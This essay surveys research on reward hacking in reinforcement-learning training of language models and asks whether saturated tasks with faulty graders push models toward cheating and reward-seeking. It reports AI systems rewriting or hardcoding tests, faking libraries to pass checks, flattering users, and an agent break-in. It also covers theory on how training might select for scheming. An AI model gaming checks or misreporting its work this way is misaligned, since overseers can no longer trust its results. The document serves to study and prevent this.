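Hacking became common some 60 steps after honest performance peaked, with half the tests still to pass. Some evidence suggests this was a real plateau. When Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests at step 180, the share of solutions that passed both suites recovered toward 49%, about its earlier peak.

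However, the grader's errors had started to matter before that. Programs that passed the incomplete suite but only part of the complete one became more common before outright hacks did. The early ability to predict the grader's verdict isn't exploitation in itself, since it also helps a model that writes honest programs, but together with the other two abilities it was a useful warning of later hacking. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, those with high scores on all three questions had a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

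Another of their experiments shows how much the timing depends on what a policy has already learned. During 80 steps on the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's ability to recognize exploits hardly changed. After the incomplete tests were restored, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Honest performance was close to its earlier peak, so a lack of room for honest improvement can't explain the whole difference.

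### When policies are slow to hack

Some policies barely learn a planted exploit. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. It measured hacking as the gap between the rewards from a flawed grader and a secure one. In a typical run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the programs counted as hacks were honest but buggy attempts that weak tests had let through.

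These policies were still making honest gains, so the result fits the headroom explanation. But the type of model seems to matter too. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that the larger GPT-OSS-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, reliably learned to hack in varied programming tasks.

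The effort an exploit takes also affects when it spreads. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hint that contained the answer. When the hint stated the answer directly (12, for example), the policy reached nearly full reward within a few steps. It took longer when the hint was a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3, and longer still with each added operation. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to find than the solution. On this view, making a task harder and making its loophole easier should have similar effects.

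### Tasks that no one can do honestly

Tasks are hardest when the tests contradict the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks. For example, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. They told models to follow the written instructions and not to change the tests. A model could pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measures how often it cheated.

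When one test expectation per task was altered so that honest work couldn't pass, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software projects. It cheated on 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. Both sets lacked an honest route, so that doesn't by itself explain the 26-fold difference. The SWE-bench tasks came with more tools and files, and so more ways to cheat.

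Instructions also made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench problems whose tests contradicted one another, the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and point out any faulty test, cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised average cheating from 33% to 38%. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a task for human attention, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

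These were finished models from 2025, so the results show when a model cheats, not what makes it learn to cheat. The same limit applies to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). It placed a hidden solution file and a bug in three puzzle games, Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, and set each game to five levels of difficulty. Most of the five models tested hacked more often as a game got harder, although each combination was played only ten times.

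One proposed reason for this is that repeated failure puts a model into something like desperation. The Decoder, a news site, reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for this in the company's model Claude by asking it to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. A pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with desperation grew stronger after each failed attempt. Claude eventually found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the model cheated more, and when they strengthened one associated with calm, it cheated less.

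Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Bad* that a less emotional pattern may matter more. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or any mention of cheating, and took the average difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story. In Qwen3.6-27B, this "task badness" signal rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an ImpossibleBench task and dropped sharply afterwards. It hardly rose in runs where the model didn't cheat.

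On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal cut this to 39%. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting desperation had a smaller effect. On another task, adding task badness raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These doses were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so the natural effect may be much weaker.

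The signal can be high without the model cheating. In 73% of the runs without cheating, it reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was about as high in honest failures as in hacks. Pressure in the prompt isn't enough to cause hacking either. Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost. This had little effect overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under more stress.

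### The case for easier training tasks

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous forum writer 1a3orn, extends these findings about finished models into an argument about training. Developers like to train on tasks that a model usually fails but can pass in, say, one of 64 attempts, so a model probably spends much of its training in the state associated with desperation. Some attempts made in that state succeed honestly. Reinforcement then strengthens everything that contributed to them, including the impulse to cheat, even if the model never acted on it.

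If so, training could encourage hacking even with a perfect grader. The four-line argument doesn't cover this case, because none of the reward has to come from grader error. As evidence, 1a3orn cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on programs written under a prompt permitting it to write code just for the tests. They removed every program that did so and left out the prompt, but the trained model still hacked far more often than before. Wong and colleagues saw a similar-looking rise in attempted hacks after removing successful ones, although their training did reward correct programs that replaced the tests.

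The essay's second argument does not depend on emotions. If a training task has no simulated user to report back to, the model can earn reward only by persisting, never by admitting defeat. A developer can add tasks that reward giving up, but if those are all short, the model may learn never to give up on long ones. The large drop in cheating when Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a way out is at least consistent with this. 1a3orn calls all of these ideas speculative and has no direct evidence about how companies build their simulated users.

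One commenter objected that an intelligent system should search frantically for anything that might work when normal methods fail. On this view, the problem would be what the model is willing to try, not its desperation. 1a3orn answered that desperation feels different from creative thinking, because a desperate person looks for options close at hand and loses sight of the purpose.

*We need to RL less* concludes that developers should stop training at the edge of a model's competence and use tasks that it passes in about four attempts on average. The post accepts that this would mean giving up the last few percent of improvement.

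Commenters doubted that developers would give up capabilities to get a model that hacks less. One had asked Anthropic's model Fable how a feature of a video game worked. No one online seemed to know, so the model found the game's decompiled source code, downloaded 84 megabytes of it and worked out the answer. "Good luck getting people to give up capabilities", the commenter wrote. Another asked what would make up for the lost ability. Someone replied that users might benefit enough from less hacking, but didn't know whether this was true.

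Another comment illustrated the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose a task the model passes 25% of the time teaches it a tenth as much as one it passes 1.5% of the time, but does a hundredth of the harm to its alignment. A developer could reach the same ability with ten times as many of the easier tasks and a tenth of the harm. Nobody has measured either ratio, but the easier tasks do supply honest successes far more reliably. At a pass rate of 25%, a group of eight attempts includes at least one success 90% of the time, compared with 11% at a pass rate of 1.5%.

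Of these studies, only Wu and Tang's directly tested easier tasks, and switching to them kept one model from exploiting the reward but not the other. Prime Intellect's results also suggest that tasks can be too easy, since "silver" spread quickly when the policy had nothing left to learn. A task that starts at 25% won't stay there if training works, so a developer would have to keep replacing tasks as the model improved.

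### What the two explanations have in common

On a pass/fail task, the honest training signal scales with p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so a little more honest effort earns almost nothing when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The headroom and difficulty explanations therefore share a condition, and much of the evidence for one fits the other equally well. They differ in how much there is to gain from a hack:

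| Honest pass rate | 1.5% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the honest signal, p(1 − p) | 0.015 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| Extra reward from a hack that replaces the answer | 0.985 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Extra reward from a separate bonus worth 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The experiments disagree mostly because they rewarded exploits differently. Prime Intellect offered a bonus separate from the task reward, and exploitation sped up at both ends of the difficulty range. In the programming experiments, replacing the tests increased reward only when the honest answer might fail, so the model had an incentive to hack on hard problems but not on solved ones.

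None of these experiments separates how often a policy succeeds from how much it could still improve. When Wu and Tang chose easier problems, they probably changed both. *SimHack* (2026) uses a fixed pool of LeetCode problems and varies whether a program can overwrite the tests or pass by satisfying only the examples in the problem statement, which suits it to comparing exploits. The missing experiment would keep the loophole fixed and vary how much the policy could still improve honestly.

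Tasks based on chance would make this possible. If the policy has to guess a fresh coin toss, its honest pass rate stays at 50% however long it trains. If it has to guess the roll of a 20-sided die, the rate stays at 5%. An experimenter could pair each of these with a task that starts at the same pass rate but follows a rule the policy can gradually learn. The rewards would vary equally within each pair at the start, so only the room for improvement would differ. The two explanations then make different predictions in two of the four cases:

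| Task | If lack of headroom drives exploitation | If difficulty drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50%, can improve | Late | Late |
| Starts at 50%, cannot improve | Early | Late |
| Starts at 5%, can improve | Late | Early |
| Starts at 5%, cannot improve | Early | Early |

The exploit would have to be equally common at the start of every run, because its initial frequency strongly affects the timing of exploitation. A loophole that gives a separate bonus is the better one to start with, because it adds the same reward in all four cases. A second set of runs could then use a hack that replaces the answer. The experimenter would regularly measure the pass rate with the loophole closed, so that cheating doesn't hide honest progress.

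Each case would also need several random seeds. Prime Intellect says a 100-step run costs $0.64 and takes half an hour. Testing four tasks with two loopholes each and five seeds per case would require 40 runs, which would cost about $26 and take 20 hours if run one after another. A model with a billion parameters may be too small to show anything like desperation, so testing 1a3orn's idea would require a larger model and a version of each task that gives some reward for admitting defeat.

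## How often real training runs reach this state

Companies that train commercial models try not to give a policy tasks it has already solved, because those tasks cost money to run and teach it almost nothing. A run should therefore rarely reach the point where the policy has solved all its training tasks. But runs often stop improving well short of a perfect score. In such a run, the policy may have solved most of the prompts, while faulty graders make some of the rest impossible to pass honestly.

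### How developers choose training tasks

Barber and Denain, working for the research institute Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them what makes a good training environment. An environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Each task has a prompt and a grader. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One wanted a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest would become learnable as the model improved. A developer might replace a task with harder ones once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

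Cost is one reason to be selective about tasks. Interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and the company Mechanize estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. However, the evidence for this selectivity comes from the stated preferences of people who build or buy tasks, not from records of training runs. Startups that sell environments often don't know how their customers use them.

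Some training algorithms select tasks automatically. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws 16 answers to each mathematics problem. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and give no training signal, so the system discards the problem for that step and draws others until the batch is full. When the researchers added this method, which they call dynamic sampling, to their other improvements, their model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 42% to 50%.

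Problems fade out of training gradually under this rule. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 16 answers almost always include both successes and failures, so the problem stays in. At a pass rate of 90%, it stays in 81% of the time, and at 99% only 15% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that the share of problems with all answers correct kept rising during training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) models this share and finds that it levels off below 100%, because the policy keeps getting mixed results on some problems. Late in a run, the whole training signal comes from these problems.

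*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a training recipe that ignores any prompt whose answers all get the same reward and permanently removes a prompt once the policy has passed it at least 90% of the time. Both rules raised the level at which the pass rate eventually settled.

### Where published training curves level off

Khatri and colleagues also provide some of the best public evidence about plateaus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. Its pass rate leveled off near 0.65.

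They describe such runs with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value in one of the smaller runs, the policy has made 80% of its total gain at 2M, 94% at 4M and 99% at 10M. The estimate of A from only the first 50,000 GPU-hours of data was 0.645, and the rest of the run matched it.

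This ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model, and better answers were possible. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model had a much higher ceiling. These differences are much larger than the margin of error of about 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues found by repeating a run three times.

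A ceiling estimated from a shorter run is less reliable than the plateau measured in the 100,000-hour run, because it is extrapolated. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same data, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0, but only 0.74 when they left out the earliest part of the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one simple model of training can produce either an S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, or a curve that rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute, which has none. How well such curves predicted later training depended on the training data and the test.

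The plateau near 0.65 also does not show that reward was rising while real performance stayed flat. The held-out problems use the same kind of automatic answer checker as the training problems, so the score that leveled off was the reward itself, including credit for wrong answers the checker accepted.

A developer is more likely to notice training reward rising while scores on an outside test stay flat. Yu and colleagues report that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. A policy that has memorized correct answers does perform better on its training problems, so a flat score on other problems doesn't establish the second premise of the four-line argument.

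In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training distribution continued to rise. Memorization can't explain that rise, because the policy had never trained on those problems. It may have been learning skills useful only for problems of that kind.

Accuracy can also fall while reward rises. In his book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma worked with one or a few GPUs and organized the book around runs that failed, so the case confirms that this happens outside planned experiments but can't be used to estimate how often. Verma also warns against trusting small tests, because a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the test was expanded to 500.

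### Faulty graders among the remaining failures

An average pass rate can hide large differences between prompts. A policy that averages 65% might always solve 65% of the problems and never solve the rest. It would then have nothing left to learn from the problems it solves, even though the run looks far from saturated. What happens next would depend on why it fails the others.

Suppose 5% of the tasks have graders that reject every honest answer, and the policy never exploits a grader. As it improves, these tasks make up a growing share of its failures:

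| Overall pass rate | Failures, as a share of all tasks | Share of failures caused by faulty graders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 100% |

A policy can legitimately reach a pass rate of at most 95%. At 90%, it has only 5 points left to gain through real improvement, though a developer might think it has 10.

Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of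 these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set, even if all 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit were sound. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

Most of the flaws OpenAI found would cause a grader to reject correct answers. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task called for a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct program that used a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

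GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required an option named edit_only, which the task description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the release notes of Django, the software it was editing. Code that adds the option can still fix the bug correctly, so passing this way doesn't necessarily mean that the tests accepted a wrong solution. But the higher score came from prior knowledge of what the tests required, not from better programming.

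### How many graders are faulty

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

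The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. It might pass them because the tests are too lenient, because it guesses a detail the tests require, or because it has seen the original solution, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

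For the saturation argument, it matters whether a faulty task passes incomplete work or fails honest work. OpenAI's agents labeled 4.1% of the tasks as having tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which lets an incomplete program pass. The engineers put 9.4% in this category, the largest difference between the two reviews. The other main faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, and misleading descriptions, which mostly make honest work fail.

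Wrong programs that pass the tests are probably more common than these figures suggest, because a pass gives an auditor less reason to check the test. The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that o3 often failed, and the filter for SWE-bench Pro used records of failed attempts as part of its evidence.

Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

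All three are test sets, and developers mostly don't publish error rates for their private training environments. Those rates could be higher, since developers need far more training tasks than test tasks and can't have several engineers review each one. They could also be lower, because Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one said that achieving this takes many rounds of revision. A common flaw is that a model can look up a bug's fix in later versions of the same repository. However, a researcher at one AI company complained that many of the website copies on sale were buggy and useless.

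When building their published system, Yu and colleagues worried that the program grading answers during training would misread roots or fractions, so they had a language model rewrite the problems to have whole-number answers. A problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now asked for the sum of the three numbers in that expression, which is 19. This prevents the grader from rejecting a correct answer because of its notation, but it lets some wrong answers pass, since 10 − 3√6 also gives 19.

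The same system originally penalized every answer that exceeded the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. When Yu and colleagues left these answers out of the updates instead, the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%. The grader error had been limiting real performance, and correcting it ended what might have looked like a plateau.

### What filtering does to faulty tasks

Removing solved tasks raises the proportion of faulty ones among those that remain. Suppose a run has 1,000 tasks, 30 of which have graders that reject every honest answer. The policy learns to solve 900 of the others honestly, and a filter removes them. The 30 faulty tasks now make up 30% of the remaining 100, up from 3% of the original pool.

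Under dynamic sampling, though, a prompt on which every answer fails drops out as well. As long as the policy never exploits the faulty graders, those 30 prompts have no effect on training. They start to matter when one of the 16 answers passes by mistake. The table assumes that the policy still has mixed results on all 70 of the other unsolved prompts:

| How often the policy exploits a faulty grader | Faulty prompts that survive the filter, out of 30 | Their share of the prompts in use |
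|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| 1 attempt in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 1 attempt in 10 | 24 | 26% |
| 1 attempt in 2 | 30 | 30% |
| 99 attempts in 100 | 4 | 6% |

The filter admits the faulty prompts mainly while the policy is learning to exploit them. At first, each of these prompts supplies a signal only about once in every two passes through the set. But GRPO reinforces a lone success in a group of 16 as strongly as it would the first correct solution to a hard problem. If the same trick works on all 30 graders, each success also makes the trick more likely on the others. Once the policy uses it nearly every time, the filter drops the prompts again because all 16 answers pass. Khatri and colleagues' rule would permanently remove them as mastered. The policy would keep the trick, and a log of pass rates would look the same as if the policy had learned to solve the prompts.

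If a grader accepts most answers, right or wrong, the policy soon passes the task almost every time and the filter removes the task. Filtering therefore limits how much a policy can learn from graders that are easy to fool, but training continues on tasks whose graders the policy can fool only occasionally.

New prompts dilute the faulty ones. If the developer replaces the 900 solved prompts with 900 new ones, and 3% of those are faulty, then 57 of the 1,000 prompts (5.7%) are faulty. The share will keep rising with each replacement unless the developer also removes prompts that the policy never solves honestly.

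The buyers in Barber and Denain's interviews try to remove impossible tasks by requiring at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This excludes most of them. But if a grader rejects every honest answer, any success during screening is a wrong answer that the grader accepted, so the impossible tasks that get through are the ones current models can already exploit. One interviewee mentioned a better safeguard, having a second person solve the task without seeing the answer.

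*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling concentrates training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts, because hard prompts rarely produce even one success in a small group and so drop out. It proposes drawing more answers for harder prompts. This finds rare correct solutions, but it would find rare exploits equally well. If the policy exploits a grader once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including at least one exploit, and a group of 256 has a 23% chance.

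Training can also make a policy stop correctly solving a hard problem that it used to solve occasionally. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, the trained models were more likely than the originals to solve a problem in one attempt, but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. When a policy stops using the strategy that a problem requires, it may get reward on that problem only when the grader makes a mistake.

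Training doesn't always cause this loss of strategies. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen rarely solved, the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training on mathematics. On tasks where more attempts no longer help, the loss matters for the saturation argument only if the grader has an error that the policy can reach. Cheng and colleagues measured the change in strategies, but the link to grader error is an inference.

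### Training on human preferences

A learned reward model's scores have no natural maximum, so prompts can't be filtered by pass rate, and differences in score can still change the policy on every prompt when it is close to its best honest performance. If the residual gains in the four-line argument are common in any kind of training, they should be common in training with a learned reward model.

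The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

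Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and decided to release it. User approval in the comparison test probably had the same bias as the thumbs-up reward, so it was a poor check on that reward.

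This episode shows that a preference score can reward worse answers in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence about saturation, because OpenAI attributes the problem to a change in what it was rewarding, and a policy can respond to a new reward whether or not it had stopped improving under the old one. That attribution is also OpenAI's own judgment about a combination of changes, and it does not rest on a published experiment that tested each change separately.

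### What developers report about hacking in training

Developers have confirmed that models reward hack in production training. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects cases from models up to early 2025. OpenAI was training a reasoning model to complete partly written software so that all its tests would pass. In one case, the model hit an error with Pandas, a standard data-analysis library, and wrote a fake local version to get past the tests. It then replaced 19 other files with stand-ins until every test passed.

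Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports that the model sometimes wrote code that worked only for the test cases, which the company traced to reward hacking during training. In an example from outside training, someone at Anthropic asked the model to speed up a program. The model first made it seven times faster, but further changes failed some of the tests, and the model then wrote the expected values directly into the code. This resembles the pattern in the saturation argument, because the model made a real improvement first and resorted to a hack when improving further became harder. But it happened within a single task, so it isn't evidence about the order in which the policy learned these behaviors.

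Other cases don't follow this order. The evaluation group METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1–2% of its runs on two sets of tasks. In one of these runs, the model had to write a faster version of a calculation, and it immediately decided to copy the answer from the reference program. In a code comment, it called this a "cheating route".

The forum post notes that many hacks come after a model has tried and failed to do the task normally, but it leaves open how often models hack tasks they could have solved. Without that figure, we can't tell whether hacking in production comes mostly from tasks that are too hard or from tasks the model has solved but can still get more reward on.

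*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) used real coding environments from the company's own training. The researchers chose environments they knew models could exploit and told the model about the exploits beforehand, either in the prompt or through training on documents that described them. The model then learned to hack during reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that production graders had errors a model could learn to exploit. It can't establish when hacking would begin in an ordinary run, because the model already knew what to look for and the environments were chosen for their flaws.

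More recent incidents are even harder to connect to a particular stage of training. *We need to RL less*, which attributes hacking to tasks that are too hard, cites the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face as a particularly blatant case. The agents were being evaluated at the time, so their behavior shows what they were willing to do after training, but not whether they learned it before or after honest performance leveled off. A developer could find out by testing saved checkpoints with the loopholes open and then closed.

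## Whether leftover reward teaches a model to pursue reward

If 30 training tasks have faulty graders and the policy learns to earn reward on all of them, it may have learned 30 narrow habits, each fitted to one grader's flaw, or one general practice of working out what the grader checks and supplying it. Training doesn't distinguish between these outcomes because both earn the same reward. A new task whose grader has a different flaw would reveal the difference, since the habits would be useless there but the general practice might still work.

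The variety of the flaws probably matters as much as the amount of reward they offer. If one trick works on all 30 graders, the policy only has to learn that trick. A method that finds every flaw is more valuable when each grader has a different one, because the policy would otherwise have to discover 30 tricks separately by chance.

### A toy model of selection for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to work out when training would favor the general practice. It sorts a policy's attempts into reward-seeking ones, in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and all the rest. Let w be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, G their average reward, and L the average reward of the rest. The overall average is then

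R = wG + (1 − w)L.

The post calls L local skill because what a policy learns in one environment may be of little use in another. The difference G − L is the skill gap.

Each of the three quantities depends on one adjustable number through an S-shaped curve that keeps the quantity between 0 and 1. The slope of R with respect to the number that sets w is w(1 − w)(G − L). Training therefore makes reward-seeking more common only while it earns more reward than the alternative, and does so slowly while reward-seeking is rare. The slope of R with respect to the number that sets local skill is (1 − w)L(1 − L).

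For example, suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and earn 0.6 on average, while the others earn 0.3. The slope is about 0.003 for w and about 0.21 for local skill, which is 70 times larger. If both respond equally fast to training, local skill will catch up while reward-seeking is still rare.

Transfer between environments can reverse this. Suppose reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over at half strength to every other, while local skill doesn't carry over. With 140 environments, the combined push toward reward-seeking is about 70 times as strong as with one, so the two slopes start out equal. This leads to the post's main hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

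The post also describes simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting points and learning speeds. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took for reward-seeking to win out. Each tenfold drop in its starting share multiplied the required number of environments by roughly the same factor. The absolute numbers mean little because the author rescaled the simulations to make them comparable. Nobody has yet tested the model on a real training run.

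### What saturation would do to the skill gap

The post doesn't discuss honest ceilings, but its equations imply that selection for reward-seeking on a task stops once ordinary skill earns full reward, because reward-seeking can't earn more. If ordinary skill instead levels off at 0.70 while reward-seeking attempts earn 0.75, reward-seeking keeps spreading.

In a single environment, the final share of reward-seeking depends on the starting share, the learning speed and the sum of the gap over all training steps. A gap that starts at 0.3 and closes steadily over 1,000 steps adds up to 150. A constant gap of 0.05 reaches the same total after 3,000 steps, and its total keeps growing. So in this model, a small gap that persists can eventually increase reward-seeking more than a large early gap that closes.

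This is an inference from a toy model, and it doesn't apply to every kind of leftover reward. L covers all attempts that aren't reward-seeking, including narrow hacks. If the policy learns a habit that exploits a grader's flaw, L rises toward G, and the gap can close without reward-seeking. The gap also doesn't arise if reasoning about the grader doesn't help, as with a proof checker that accepts no false proofs. A lasting gap requires grader errors that a policy can find by reasoning about the grader but can't easily exploit through fixed habits.

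Among several objections to *Physics of RL*, one commenter wanted the model to include the resources each strategy requires, which could make reward-seeking more or less likely. Learning a separate skill for every environment takes a lot of resources, so a policy might turn to reward-seeking to reach the same performance with fewer. But if reward-seeking attempts still need the local skill to succeed, the reasoning about reward adds nothing and shouldn't be learned. The post also leaves out penalties on long reasoning. If thinking about the grader lowers reward by 0.03, a gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.02. On solved tasks the gap falls from 0 to −0.03, so training there would make reward-seeking rarer.

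Another objection was that transfer isn't unique to reward-seeking. General skills such as arithmetic are also useful in many environments and would raise L everywhere. A third commenter suggested that reasoning about reward might help a policy discover good strategies even if it earned little at first, but thought it quite plausible that task-specific motives would do this better.

The author acknowledges that the model unrealistically treats the two skills as separate. A reward-seeking attempt at a programming task presumably uses whatever the policy has learned about programming, so G would rise along with L. The author expects this would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

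### Small steps and the size of the reward

Cotra claims that honesty doesn't maximize reward, but a commenter on her essay argues that training might not find the strategy that does, because it changes a policy in small steps. The policy should therefore manipulate its graders badly before it can manipulate them well. If developers catch and penalize clumsy attempts, for instance by staging opportunities to cheat or bringing in better graders at random, those attempts earn less reward than not trying at all. Training then moves the policy away from manipulation before it gets good at it. In the toy model, this is the case where G starts below L, so w shrinks.

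The reply assumes that skill at manipulation grows smoothly. Another commenter pointed out that this growth could be continuous and still very steep. A policy might also become capable of deception without practicing it. A model that already pursues reward could learn psychology and planning from legitimate tasks, consider deceiving its graders, judge the risk too high, and wait until it is likely to succeed. Developers would then see no clumsy early attempts to penalize. However, this scenario assumes that the model already pursues reward, so it doesn't explain how training would produce that goal.

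Failing at a hack early on doesn't seem, by itself, to do much to stop models from trying it again. Wu and Tang's models first rewrote the tests so badly that their own programs failed them, but the models returned to the hack later. Those failed attempts earned no reward but carried no extra penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the safeguard in the reply.

The starting policy also matters. Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first. A policy that starts with honest strategies or narrow habits may therefore keep them, even if reward-seeking would eventually get more reward.

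How much extra reward it would take to favor a model that games training depends on what Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls slack, meaning how far a model can fall short of the maximum reward and still be a possible outcome of training. With little slack, even a small shortfall counts heavily against an honest model, while with more slack, gaming would have to bring a larger advantage to be favored. Carlsmith also counts the additional reasoning that gaming requires as a disadvantage.

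Slack probably depends on the training algorithm too. Because GRPO scales up small, consistent differences in reward, even a slight advantage from reward-seeking may be enough for training to reinforce it when scores are open-ended and the policy is near the highest score it can get by doing the task honestly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues the intended task and a model that pursues reward behave the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what models believed the grader rewarded and checking whether their behavior changed to match.

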